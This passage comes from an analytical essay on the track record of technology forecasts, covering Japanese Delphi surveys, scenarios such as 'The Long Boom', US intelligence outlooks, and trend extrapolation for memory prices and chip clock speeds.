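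Suppose that expert $i$ expects the event in year $m_i$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ years. If every expert has equal weight, the variance of the combined forecast is

$$\text{average of } \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \text{variance of the } m_i.$$

A Delphi survey records only the disagreement between experts, not each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose each expert's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 years, and their expected dates differ with a standard deviation of 4 years. The combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{100+16}$, or about 10.8 years. A second round that halves the disagreement to 2 years makes the panel look twice as sure, but it reduces the combined uncertainty by only about 5%, to 10.2 years.

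In the foreword to NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), the committee's chair acknowledged that the results show the distribution of expert opinion and "do not necessarily represent 'the truth.'" Graders cannot assess calibration from such a distribution, which is one reason later surveys of AI researchers have asked for probabilities.

### Ten percent or 68 percent

In the winter of 2009–10, NISTEP's panels graded each topic in the first five surveys as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. Yokoo reports that about 70% were fully or partly realised. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research institute, counted fully and partly realised topics separately in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011). The table gives its figures, which use grades that panels gave about 20 years after each survey.

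| Survey | Topics | Year of grading | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Of the topics in the 1992 survey, 10% were fully realised and 68% were at least partly realised. The gap is about as wide as the one between Fye and colleagues' 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76%, but here both figures come from the same verdicts on the same forecasts, and differ only in whether partial realisation counts. Neither the 10% nor the 68% is quite a hit rate, because the surveys looked 30 years ahead and some topics were not yet due.

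The fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% may reflect a change in the topics rather than worse forecasting. Topics with near-term dates, which tend to be realised more often, made up 24% of the 1971 survey but only 2% of the 1992 one. The share of topics about a technology coming into widespread use rose from 19% to 27%. 未来工学研究所 notes that these topics are hard to judge because they depend on social conditions, and that they are often rated "partly realised".

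"Partly realised" was a generous category. It included topics that had come true only in part, and topics that had come true on one interpretation but not on another. By the end of 2009 the panels considered 13 topics from the 1992 survey to have come true more than five years early, all of them only partly. These included AI that imitates the brain's thought processes, which the experts had expected in 2017; an explanation of how individuals age, applied in anti-ageing therapy, expected in 2018; and tourism around the earth by spaceship, expected in 2016. Partial credit for space tourism is reasonable, since a few very rich people had paid to visit the International Space Station by 2009. For the AI and ageing topics, "partly realised" seems to mean little more than that research was making progress.

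The graders also had little time. According to NISTEP's schedule, each of the 12 panels dealt with the old topics at one meeting in January 2010, where it also reviewed interim results from the new survey. The five old surveys contain 4,320 topics, or 360 per panel. Earlier panels had already graded most of them, and members may have prepared beforehand, but the panels could not have discussed the evidence for each topic at length. The Japanese original of Yokoo's article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), adds that the panels agreed on each verdict by discussion, so there is one grade per topic and no measure of how much the graders disagreed.

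*未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (未来工学研究所, 2023), a later and more careful evaluation, covered 1,596 topics. These came from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, plus 147 from 1992 that the earlier graders had marked as not realised. The institute's staff looked for press releases and news reports on each topic, asked NISTEP's network of experts about the unclear ones, and asked people with forecasting experience about those still in doubt. About 70% of the topics were fully or partly realised. Excluding the 147 topics from 1992 would make little difference, as the rate for the rest would be 77% if none of the 147 had since come true and 67% if all of them had. NISTEP published its own report on 20-year-old topics, *科学技術の中長期展望に対する評価* (黒木 and 横尾, 2023), that August.

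Better evidence-gathering therefore didn't change the overall figure much. But the 70% includes both fully and partially realised topics, and the institute's rules counted a topic with an unclear definition as partially realised if it had come true to some extent.

### Which fields did well

In the first five surveys, topics on the environment, safety, health and life science had the highest combined rates. Information and communication topics did well on the stricter measure of full realisation, which fits the three collections in which computing forecasts did better than others. Transport and energy topics did badly.

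The result for life science depends heavily on counting partly realised topics. The 1992 panel dated 46 life-science topics to 2010 or later, and the graders marked 29 of them as fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. Nine of the 13 "early" topics came from life science or medicine. Yokoo concludes that progress in these fields can come sooner than experts expect. That may be true, but goals such as explaining the basis of emotion also have no clear point of completion, so a grader can nearly always find partial success.

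The graders most often blamed technical problems when a topic failed. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and construction. In communications, rival technologies had replaced about 30% of the unrealised topics from the 1987 and 1992 surveys. For example, the 1992 panel expected a digital telephone network called ISDN to link almost every country by 2004. The panel was right that people would want to send data around the world, but the internet met that demand and made such a network unnecessary.

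### Dates that kept moving

NISTEP's graders did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say when a technology arrived, so there is no figure for the surveys' average timing error. Topics that appeared in several surveys give some idea of how wrong the dates could be. The table shows the forecasts for one such topic, a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body. Some surveys have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science.

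| Survey | Forecast year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |

From 1977 to 1992 the forecast date slipped by 14 to 18 years, about as fast as time passed. In 2010 the experts expected a drug that prevents the spread to exist by 2023 and to be in general use by 2032. The forecast for traffic control in large cities slipped similarly, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth. In both cases the experts seem to have been expressing a belief that the technology would arrive later in their careers, more than predicting a particular year.

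Repeated topics also affect the overall rates. A grader who counts every listing records the cancer topic as seven misses in four surveys, although the panels were repeating one mistake.

The experts' predictions could also be far too late. In the 1997 survey, they expected cloning of livestock from body cells to be in practical use by 2015. Just after they answered, in February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. One sheep is not practical use, so counting the prediction as 18 years too late would be too harsh, but the panel clearly did not expect the breakthrough. The dates in NISTEP's *科学技術の中長期発展に係る俯瞰的予測調査* (2005) imply that experts expected scientists to turn ordinary body cells back into stem cells by about 2015. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto did it with mouse cells in 2006.

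Yokoo attributes the surveys' wrong forecast on cloning to their use of the median. If a tenth of the panel knows that a breakthrough is close, their answers hardly move the median. The surveys are better at predicting steady progress than sudden jumps.

### Do second rounds and expertise help?

The second round clearly produces agreement. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds of the 2015 survey and found that opinions converged, especially on dates. The predicted dates for about 20% of topics moved two or three years later, and the spread of dates often narrowed by five years.

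This doesn't show that the second answers were more accurate. Testing that would require the actual years, which NISTEP's graders did not establish even for the older surveys. A later date would have been more accurate for the cancer topic but not for cloning, and a shift of two or three years is small compared with either error. NISTEP attributes the convergence to some respondents adopting the majority view. That helps if the people who change their minds know least, but if they just prefer not to stand out, the survey loses information.

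It is also unclear whether specialists gave earlier dates than other respondents. NISTEP says previous surveys had shown that experts tend to rate their own field highly. To check for this bias, the 2005 survey also asked respondents about areas outside their specialty. But those questions covered an area's likely benefits and the quality of Japanese research in it, not dates, and specialists may rate their field highly without expecting results any sooner.

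If specialists are too optimistic about dates, the method gives them a lot of influence over the results. The panels that wrote the topics also nominated respondents, and people with no knowledge of a topic skipped it. In the 2010 survey, an average of only 53% of a panel's respondents answered each topic. If most respondents shared a bias, it would shift the median without widening the spread, so nobody could detect it from the results. But the 2010 survey also recorded each respondent's expertise on each topic, and many of the predicted dates have now passed, so a grader could compare the dates given by specialists and non-specialists with what happened.

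### Checks on other panels

Germany ran a similar survey in the early 1990s, and Britain ran one in 1994–95. NISTEP (1994) compared the Japanese and German results. Comparing countries can show whether a forecast reflects local enthusiasm, but two panels that read the same journals can easily make the same mistake.

The most impressive accuracy claim comes from TechCast, an online forecasting project founded by the management professor William Halal. Its experts estimate when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti cite Halal's report that the average error of forecasts with a ten-year horizon was between about three years late and one year early. If most of the individual forecasts were that close, most would pass the 30% rule, which allows an error of three years at that horizon. In Fye and colleagues' study, only 38–39% of the forecasts for up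 to ten years ahead passed the rule.

However, TechCast assessed its own forecasts, and apparently relied on experts' opinions to decide whether a technology had reached 30% adoption. This leaves room for judgment about when each technology arrived. The average may also omit technologies that have not arrived. An outside check using sales or survey data would be much more convincing.

The psychologists Frederick Parente and Janet Anderson-Parente checked a much smaller set of predictions after 30 years. In 1981 a panel predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved correct. The negative predictions make this a better test, because a panel can't do well just by naming things that will arrive eventually. But someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time,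 and the true success rate could be from about 49% to 88%. Mental health care also depends on laws and budgets as much as on inventions, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of new technology.

### Topics missing from the list

Experts in a Delphi survey can only date the topics that the organisers give them. Two NISTEP researchers, 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, counted the topics in each survey that mention "AI" or "artificial intelligence":

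| 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The two peaks have been linked to the AI booms that began in the 1980s and the 2010s. None of the 832 topics in the 2010 survey mentioned AI. Two years later, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which drew the industry's attention to deep learning.

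The word count makes the gap look a little larger than it was, because some topics described AI without naming it. The 2005 panel expected electronic secretaries with speech recognition to be common by 2016. That was about right, since most new smartphones had a voice assistant by then. The panel also expected that by 2014 people could use the web as an encyclopedia, with software that summarised the important points and answered questions. Google began to show short answers taken from web pages at about that time, and NISTEP's graders might have graded the prediction "partly realised" on that basis. Software that could summarise many pages on request reached the public with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which makes the timing error +8 or +9 years.

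## Narrative scenarios of the 2010s and 2020s

A narrative scenario joins many developments into one story, whereas a Delphi panel dates each development separately. Examples include Kurzweil's chapters on 2009 and 2019 and, more recently, the AI Futures Project's AI 2027. Some authors describe the future they consider most likely, and a grader can treat that story as a forecast. Others describe several possible futures to prepare readers for whichever one arrives. If someone describes four different versions of 2015, at least three of them won't happen, and it would be unreasonable to count those three as errors.

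Many scenarios fall between these two kinds. In July 1997 the futurist Peter Schwartz and the editor Peter Leyden published "The Long Boom" in Wired magazine. They called it "a scenario, one possible future", but it was the only future they described at length, and Wired told readers on the cover that they were "facing 25 years of prosperity". A writer for The Good Men Project argued that offering only one scenario made it a forecast. That seems right, so graders can fairly hold Schwartz and Leyden to it.

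### The arithmetic of detail

Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, but the author can still expect eight of them to happen. A critic who says the story didn't happen and an admirer who says most of it was right may both be correct.

The steps in a real story usually depend on each other. Suppose all ten depend on steady economic growth, which has an 80% chance. With growth, each step has a 95% chance, and without it, 20%. Each step still has an overall chance of $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 80\%$, so the author still expects eight to come true. But the chance of the whole story is now

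$$0.8 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.2^{10} \approx 48\%.$$

Dependence between the steps also raises the chance that at most two of the ten come true, from less than 1 in 10,000 to about 14%. However strong the dependence, the whole story cannot be more likely than its least likely step.

If each step requires the one before it, and has an 80% chance once that one has happened, the whole story again has an 11% chance. But the author should then expect only about 3.6 steps to come true, because one failure rules out every later step.

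Extra detail can make a story seem more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was, and this group gave higher probabilities.

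### "The Long Boom"

Nobody seems to have scored the whole of "The Long Boom". The published reviews are essays by people who chose which passages to discuss. In *The end of the Long Boom* (2022), the journalist Will Dunn gave Schwartz and Leyden credit for some of their technology forecasts. They expected videophones to catch on around 2005, which Dunn matched to the first iPhone, released in 2007. That phone couldn't make video calls, but the forecast was a good one because Skype had offered them on computers since about the start of 2006. Schwartz and Leyden also expected Intel to build a chip with a billion transistors around 2010. Dunn dates that chip to 2005, a timing error of −5 years.

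Their forecasts about politics and the environment did much worse. Dunn's examples include the forecast that electric cars would end the age of oil in 2008, when the oil price reached a then-record high. They also expected Britain to adopt the euro in the early 2000s and China to become more democratic as it grew. In 1999 Schwartz and Leyden expanded the article into a book with the entrepreneur Joel Hyatt. They based their vision on sustainable growth of 4% to 6% a year, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom*. Over the next two decades US growth averaged about 2%, and world growth less than 4%.

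Some of Schwartz and Leyden's forecasts came true only for a while. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Dave Karpf lists several passages that he finds tough to read today, including a prediction that a strong US economy would fill the treasury and solve the deficit problem by about 2000. The US government did run surpluses from 1998 to 2001. Schwartz and Leyden expected the money to pay for new efforts to solve stubborn social problems, but the deficit returned in 2002. A grader would have marked the forecast correct in 2000 but probably wrong in 2020.

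The article is now best known for a sidebar of ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short. They include a new cold war between the United States and China, a Russian kleptocracy, climate change that disrupts the food supply, and a plague. Dunn called the list "spookily accurate". Screenshots of it circulate on social media every year or so, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirmed that it is genuine.

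The spoilers look less accurate when read literally. The plague on the list kills more than 200 million people, while covid-19 killed perhaps 15 to 30 million. In *WIRED magazine predicts the 21st century... in 1997*, Belshaw paraphrases another spoiler as European integration that "grinds to a halt", but the European Union launched a common currency and grew from 15 members to 27, even after Britain left. A third is a social and cultural backlash that stops progress dead. A strict grader would fail all three. The spoilers also had no dates, and Karpf notes that Schwartz and Leyden did not discuss how likely they were.

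Leyden assessed his own work in a 2022 essay, quoted by Karpf, and wrote that the broad story had "pretty much played out by 2020". Internet users had grown from 25 million to 4 billion, China's economy from less than $1 trillion to $15 trillion, and the Dow Jones share index from 5,000 to 30,000. He admitted that progress on climate change had been slower than he expected and that nobody had reached Mars. He added that all ten spoilers had appeared in some form but had not stopped the broad story.

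Leyden and Schwartz had presented the spoilers as events that could end the boom. If all ten happened and the boom continued, they were wrong about what it depended on, which undermines this defence. Karpf describes such scenarios as predictions with built-in deniability, and that description fits here.

Share prices also rose for reasons other than the ones they gave. Dunn attributes the long rise after 2009 to central banks, which made borrowing extremely cheap and created more than $10 trillion in new money. That explanation leaves out the enormous profits of companies such as Apple. But productivity growth in Britain fell over the same period, which is hard to reconcile with a boom in which new technology makes everyone more productive.

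### Coates, Mahaffie and Hines on 2025

The futurists Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines gave graders much more material. Their 1997 book of scenarios for 2025 came out of a three-year project for 18 large organisations, which insisted on a best guess. They based the scenarios on 107 numbered assumptions about 2025, of which they considered 83 highly probable and the other 24 slightly less so.

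Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, rated all 107 with 16 years still to go:

| Hines's rating in 2009 | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 71 | 66% |
| Needs a boost | 24 | 22% |
| Coming soon | 8 | 8% |
| Already happening | 4 | 4% |

Hines compared his 66% with a review by Edward Cornish, a former editor of The Futurist, who had checked 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue 30 years later and found 23 of them right (68%). Hines called the two results "amazingly close". But his 66% isn't a hit rate, because unlike Cornish, he was mostly guessing what would happen.

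Some of the forecasts were also very optimistic. One was that energy use per person in advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines rated it "on track" but conceded that it would not happen if present trends continued. He gave the same rating to a global currency, because of the euro, and to harvesting Antarctic icebergs for water.

Hines recognised that he might be biased, so he asked other professional futurists to rate the list. More than a dozen did, and their average was 3.42 out of 5, compared with his 4.05. They gave lower scores than he did in eight of the nine categories. Neither average measures accuracy in the usual sense, because the book would have received the lowest possible score if all its forecasts had come true by 2009. Hines's scale gives 1 to a forecast that is already happening, 2 to one that is coming soon, 3 to one that needs a boost, and 4 or 5 to one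 that is on track.

Nobody seems to have regraded the list since 2025 arrived, but some entries are easy to check. Coates and colleagues expected about 8.4 billion people, and there were about 8.2 billion. Three forecasts that Hines had rated "on track" have not come true: a global currency, irrigation with Antarctic icebergs, and online voting in elections in most advanced nations. One of the "slightly less probable" forecasts did very well. It said AI would flourish as a tool for helping professionals, doing routine tasks, checking software and teaching. These are a few conspicuous examples, too selective to show how accurate the whole list was.

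The closest thing to a final review is Washingtonian's *In 1994, the World Future Society Predicted Life in 2025*, a short magazine piece about an earlier report by Coates with very similar assumptions. The reviewer thought Coates did best on technology, especially the internet, and poorly on society. He had expected universal health care in the United States, affordable factory-built homes, and a stabilizing worldwide middle class. He missed the rise of authoritarian governments and the damage the internet would do to trust. The reviewer was too harsh about lifespan. Coates wrote that more people in advanced countries would live to their mid-80s, and the reviewer counted this as wrong because life expectancy had gone down. Life expectancy dipped during the pandemic, but in most rich countries it was still several years higher than in 1994.

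### Government outlooks for 2010, 2015 and 2020

The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, has published a Global Trends report about every four years since 1997. The published reviews of the first three are all informal, and none gives a hit rate.

The first report looked ahead to 2010. Its worst error was probably about North Korea, where the analysts expected a transformation that would end military tension on the peninsula. They also wrote that the weakening of Russia's central government would be hard to reverse. They foresaw neither the Asian financial crisis that began later in 1997 nor the global one of 2008, as The Washington Times (2012) pointed out. They were right that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010.

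The intelligence newsletter NightWatch, in a review republished as Townhall's *A Look at Government Predictions from 1997* (2012), found it hard to imagine a more mistaken assessment. The reviewer argued that nearly every judgment assumed, without saying so, that the world economy would keep growing, so they all failed together in the crisis of 2008. This is a real case of the growth example in the arithmetic above. But the reviewer overstates the argument, because world output shrank only in 2009 and was still far larger in 2010 than in 1997, and the North Korea forecast would have failed in any economy.

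*What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* (Pavgi, 2014) reviews only the passages about conflict in the second report, which was published at the end of 2000. The analysts did well on China's growing military power and on loose terrorist networks that would use the internet. They did not foresee an attack like that of September 11, 2001, and they expected the world economy to return to the growth rates of the 1960s. Many of the other passages are about what "could" happen, for example that before 2015 Iraq could test a missile able to reach the United States, and that Iran could test one as early as 2001. Neither did, but Mullins's rule would exclude both statements because of the word "could".

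Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) sorted highlights from the third report into six that were right, three that were partly right and four that were wrong. The reviewer chose the 13 items because they were interesting, so 6 out of 13 is weak evidence of how accurate the whole 119-page report was. Some items also come from the report's fictional scenarios. The reviewer counted "America First" groups as a hit, although they appear in an invented diary by a UN secretary-general, and a clash over Taiwan as a miss, although it was one possibility among several. The report's direct forecasts are fairer tests. The analysts expected North Korea to have nuclear-capable missiles that could reach the United States well before 2020, and it tested one with that range in 2017. They thought it improbable that Moscow would reassert control over former Soviet states,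 but Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014, just over nine years after the report came out.

Reviewers' verdicts on the Russia forecasts have depended on when they were writing. Before its fifth report, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic review of the first four, which it summarised in *Track Record of Global Trends Works*. The reviewers praised the analysts for getting the directions right, "China up, Russia down", but found that they tended to underestimate the speed of change and said too little about sudden breaks. In 2014 David Gordon, a main author of the second report, still defended the view of Russia as a great power in decline. By 2020, Defense One's reviewer was listing "Russia as a down-and-out power" among the errors. Both verdicts have some merit, since a country can decline economically and still invade its neighbours.

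RAND's outlook for 2015 has no published score. Anton, Silberglitt and Schneider (2001), in *The Global Technology Revolution*, covered biotechnology, nanotechnology and materials, and how these would combine with information technology. Their summary opens by stating that life in 2015 "will be revolutionized" in every dimension, and a grader would first have to decide what counts as a revolution. They added "wild cards" that might arrive if researchers overcame the barriers in time, and a forecast with that condition can't fail. RAND's 2006 successor, *The Global Technology Revolution 2020, In-Depth Analyses*, by Silberglitt, Anton and colleagues, gave a new outlook for 2020 and did not evaluate the earlier one.

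### Direction, date and cause

A forecaster can be right about where things are heading and wrong about when they get there, or right about both for the wrong reason. Four examples from these works show the difference:

| Forecast | Direction | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Long Boom": a billion-transistor chip around 2010 | Right | Came five years sooner | Right: chipmakers kept shrinking transistors |
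| "The Long Boom": the US deficit ends by about 2000 | Right until 2002 | Right | Largely right: a strong economy raised tax receipts |
| Coates and colleagues: machines that mimic or surpass human learning by 2025 | Right | Roughly right | Wrong: they expected this from expert systems |
| Global Trends 2020, in a fictional scenario: a new caliphate wins followers online | Right | Within the period | Wrong: a fairly moderate preacher founds it, not a terrorist group |

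The third row matters most for technology. Expert systems are programs that follow rules written by human specialists, but the machines that learned well by 2025 were neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. An investor who believed the forecast in 1997 and bought shares in expert-system companies would have been right that machines would learn well, but would still have lost money. Similarly, a government that expected a moderate preacher would have prepared for diplomacy rather than war.

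### Scenarios as preparation

Scenario planners often reply that accuracy isn't the purpose. Hines writes that a good forecast "stimulates your thinking and leads to subsequent action", and that a correct one may just end up in a file. The National Intelligence Council states in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* that it aims to help readers prepare for "an array of possible futures". GPPi's *Foresight Myths Debunked* (2025) argues that foresight prepares people for possibilities that their biases lead them to dismiss.

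Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* also points out that policies based on a forecast may change the future it describes. If the Taiwan scenario helped persuade anyone to prevent a war, it would be wrong to count it as a miss. But this excuse applies only to events that readers could influence, so it can't explain a wrong forecast of world population or economic growth.

Planners also cannot ignore accuracy completely. The 18 organisations that paid for the Coates project wanted help deciding what research to fund, and for that it matters whether fuel cells or neural networks are coming.

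If scenarios are meant to improve decisions, they should be judged by whether they do, and the reviews of these works contain almost no evidence on that. In an extract in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), Horowitz and Tetlock doubt that anyone can forecast much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead. In a passage reproduced by Giddy Minds (2012), they still see value in producing Global Trends, because the work connects intelligence analysts with outsiders and makes policymakers think about the long term. This judgment is plausible, but they don't measure either benefit. Planners most often cite the oil company Shell, whose scenarios are supposed to have prepared its managers for the oil shock of 1973. Much of that account comes from Shell's own planners, and nobody can observe how the company would have done without the scenarios.

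The COVID-19 pandemic is a discouraging example. Schwartz and Leyden listed a plague among their spoilers in 1997, and the Global Trends analysts wrote in 2004 that a pandemic could slow or stop globalisation. In early 2020 many governments still ran short of masks and tests.

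## Extrapolating trends in computing

Some of the better forecasts in "The Long Boom", such as the billion-transistor chip, simply extended a measured trend. Computing has some of the longest and steadiest trends of any technology, so trend extrapolation is most likely to work there. Such a forecast usually assumes that the trend will continue, that it will make some product possible, and that people will use the product. Only the last assumption failed in Dixon's forecast about home phone lines, but a hit rate counts that miss the same as one where the trend itself stopped.

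### Back-testing a trend

Researchers can use old data to check whether trends tend to continue, instead of waiting decades for new data. In a *back-test*, they take an old series of prices, hide everything after a certain year, forecast the hidden prices and measure the error. They then repeat this for every possible cutoff year.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six forecasting formulas against historical data on 62 technologies. Their main result was that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). Under *Wright's law*, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Under the generalised *Moore's law*, it falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two are hard to tell apart because production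 tends to grow exponentially, so each doubling takes about the same time. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law was again only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. They collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. They then made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous six years of data, which gives five yearly changes.

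Their model is a *random walk with drift*. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Shocks accumulate, so an unusually good year lowers the cost in every later year too. To forecast $h$ years ahead, one estimates $\mu$ as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it. The error has two sources. The $h$ future shocks add a variance of $hK^2$. The estimate of $\mu$ has a variance of $K^2/m$, and extending it over $h$ years multiplies that by $h^2$. The total is

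$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, the bracket is 20 + 80 = 100, so most of the error comes from misjudging the rate of progress. With 36 past changes, the bracket is about 31.

The actual errors grew with the horizon in roughly this proportion, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. Good years tend to follow good years, so Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between successive shocks. The corrected model fits the errors well at nearly every horizon. But they chose the strength of the correlation to match the size of the errors, so the model is tested only by how well it fits the way errors grow with the horizon.

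The model assumes that each technology has a constant average rate of improvement and constant volatility, that the shocks follow a bell curve, and that all technologies share the same correlation. It has no term for a trend that breaks. Several trends in the data did break, and the measured errors include the effects, but the model gives a technology that is about to hit a physical limit the same interval as one that isn't.

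The choice of technologies also makes the results look somewhat better than a forecaster could expect. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting in 1960 would not have known to exclude nuclear power. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and only four are electronic hardware. Some evidence also suggests that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

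One of their forecasts extended the trend in solar panel prices into what was then the future. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the trend gives about $0.27 by 2024, in 2013 dollars. By then panels sold for roughly $0.10 to $0.25, depending on the market and the measure, so the price fell at least as fast as forecast.

### A 20-year forecast of memory prices

Farmer and Lafond based their estimates for DRAM, a computer's main memory, on 37 years of prices, which give 36 yearly changes. The natural logarithm of the cost fell by an average of 0.45 a year, and $K$ was 0.38. Over 20 years the expected fall is 9, so the central forecast is that memory will become about 8,100 ($e^9$) times cheaper.

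If the shocks are independent, the standard deviation of the error is $0.38\sqrt{31.1}$, or about 2.1. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, which is a factor of about 64. Memory could become anywhere from about 130 to 520,000 times cheaper. With Farmer and Lafond's correlation between shocks, 31.1 becomes about 57, and the range widens to between 29 and 2.3 million times cheaper.

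These ranges also imply errors in timing. At the average pace, prices take about nine years to fall 64-fold, and 12 to 13 years to fall by the width of the wider range. So even if the trend holds, a forecast that memory will reach some price in 20 years could easily be off by a decade. From 2005 to early 2025, memory became roughly a hundred times cheaper after inflation, which is just outside the narrower range and inside the wider one.

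Fast-improving technologies also tend to be the most volatile. DRAM's $K$ is several times that of most of the chemicals, and DNA sequencing, which improved fastest, has the largest $K$ in the sample.

Kurzweil's 1999 book shows how far off a forecast without an uncertainty range can be. He expected memory chip capacity to keep doubling every 18 months, so that a million billion bits, his estimate of the brain's memory, would cost about $1,000 by 2023. At 2023 prices, that much memory cost roughly $250,000.

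### The industry's roadmaps

Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of costs, but for decades computer buyers cared at least as much about clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. The semiconductor industry forecast both speed and size in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which had a new edition every other year. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition, according to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) by Andrew Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's chip design group.

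The table compares clock speeds from two editions with those of leading Intel desktop chips, in billions of steps per second (GHz). The 1999 figures come from Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*.

| Year | 1999 roadmap | 2001 roadmap | Leading Intel desktop chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
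| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| 2013 | – | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 4.0 |

The roadmaps' clock-speed forecasts were accurate for about four years and then badly wrong. The industry also became more optimistic just before the trend stopped, and its 2001 forecast for 2005 was further off than its 1999 forecast. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reported that in July 2005, when Intel's clock speeds had already been flat for months, roadmap committee member Bob Doering called the next edition's targets "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures. That edition predicted clock speeds above 12 GHz by 2009, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The MANYCORE Revolution* (2009), and the committee cut the figure drastically two years after that edition. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a chapter in an engineering handbook,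 also predicted 10 GHz within five years when the fastest chips ran at just over 3 GHz.

The forecasts of size were much more accurate. Engineers measure size by the *half-pitch*, half the distance from one wire to the next in the densest part of a chip. The 2001 roadmap forecast a half-pitch of 22 nanometres (billionths of a metre) for 2016. That year, the most advanced memory chips were at about 18 to 20 nanometres and Intel's processors at about 26. The 2005 edition, as published by JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association, forecast 14 nanometres for 2020, and the best factories came very close to that. Over the same 15 years, the committee's forecasts were off by about a fifth for size and by a factor of seven for speed.

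The roadmap was partly a list of targets. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of its tensions, and the committee used the name "red bricks" for requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Chipmakers also used the schedule to coordinate with their suppliers, which helped the size forecasts come true. But other people treated the numbers as predictions. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has a chart of rising clock speeds. According to its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, the points for 2001 to 2016 came from the roadmap's 2002 update. Most of those points were forecasts, so the chart was not independent evidence for the industry's optimism.

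### Why speed stopped and density didn't

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors could also be faster without overheating. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

$$C V^2 f,$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), $V$ the supply voltage and $f$ the clock speed. Suppose a new generation shrinks every length to 0.7 of what it was. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the clock can run $1/0.7$ times as fast. Power per transistor is then $0.7 \times 0.7^2 / 0.7 = 0.49$ of its old value. Each transistor also takes up 0.49 of its old area, so the chip produces the same heat per square millimetre as before. This is *Dennard scaling*, and it allowed manufacturers to raise clock speeds with each generation.

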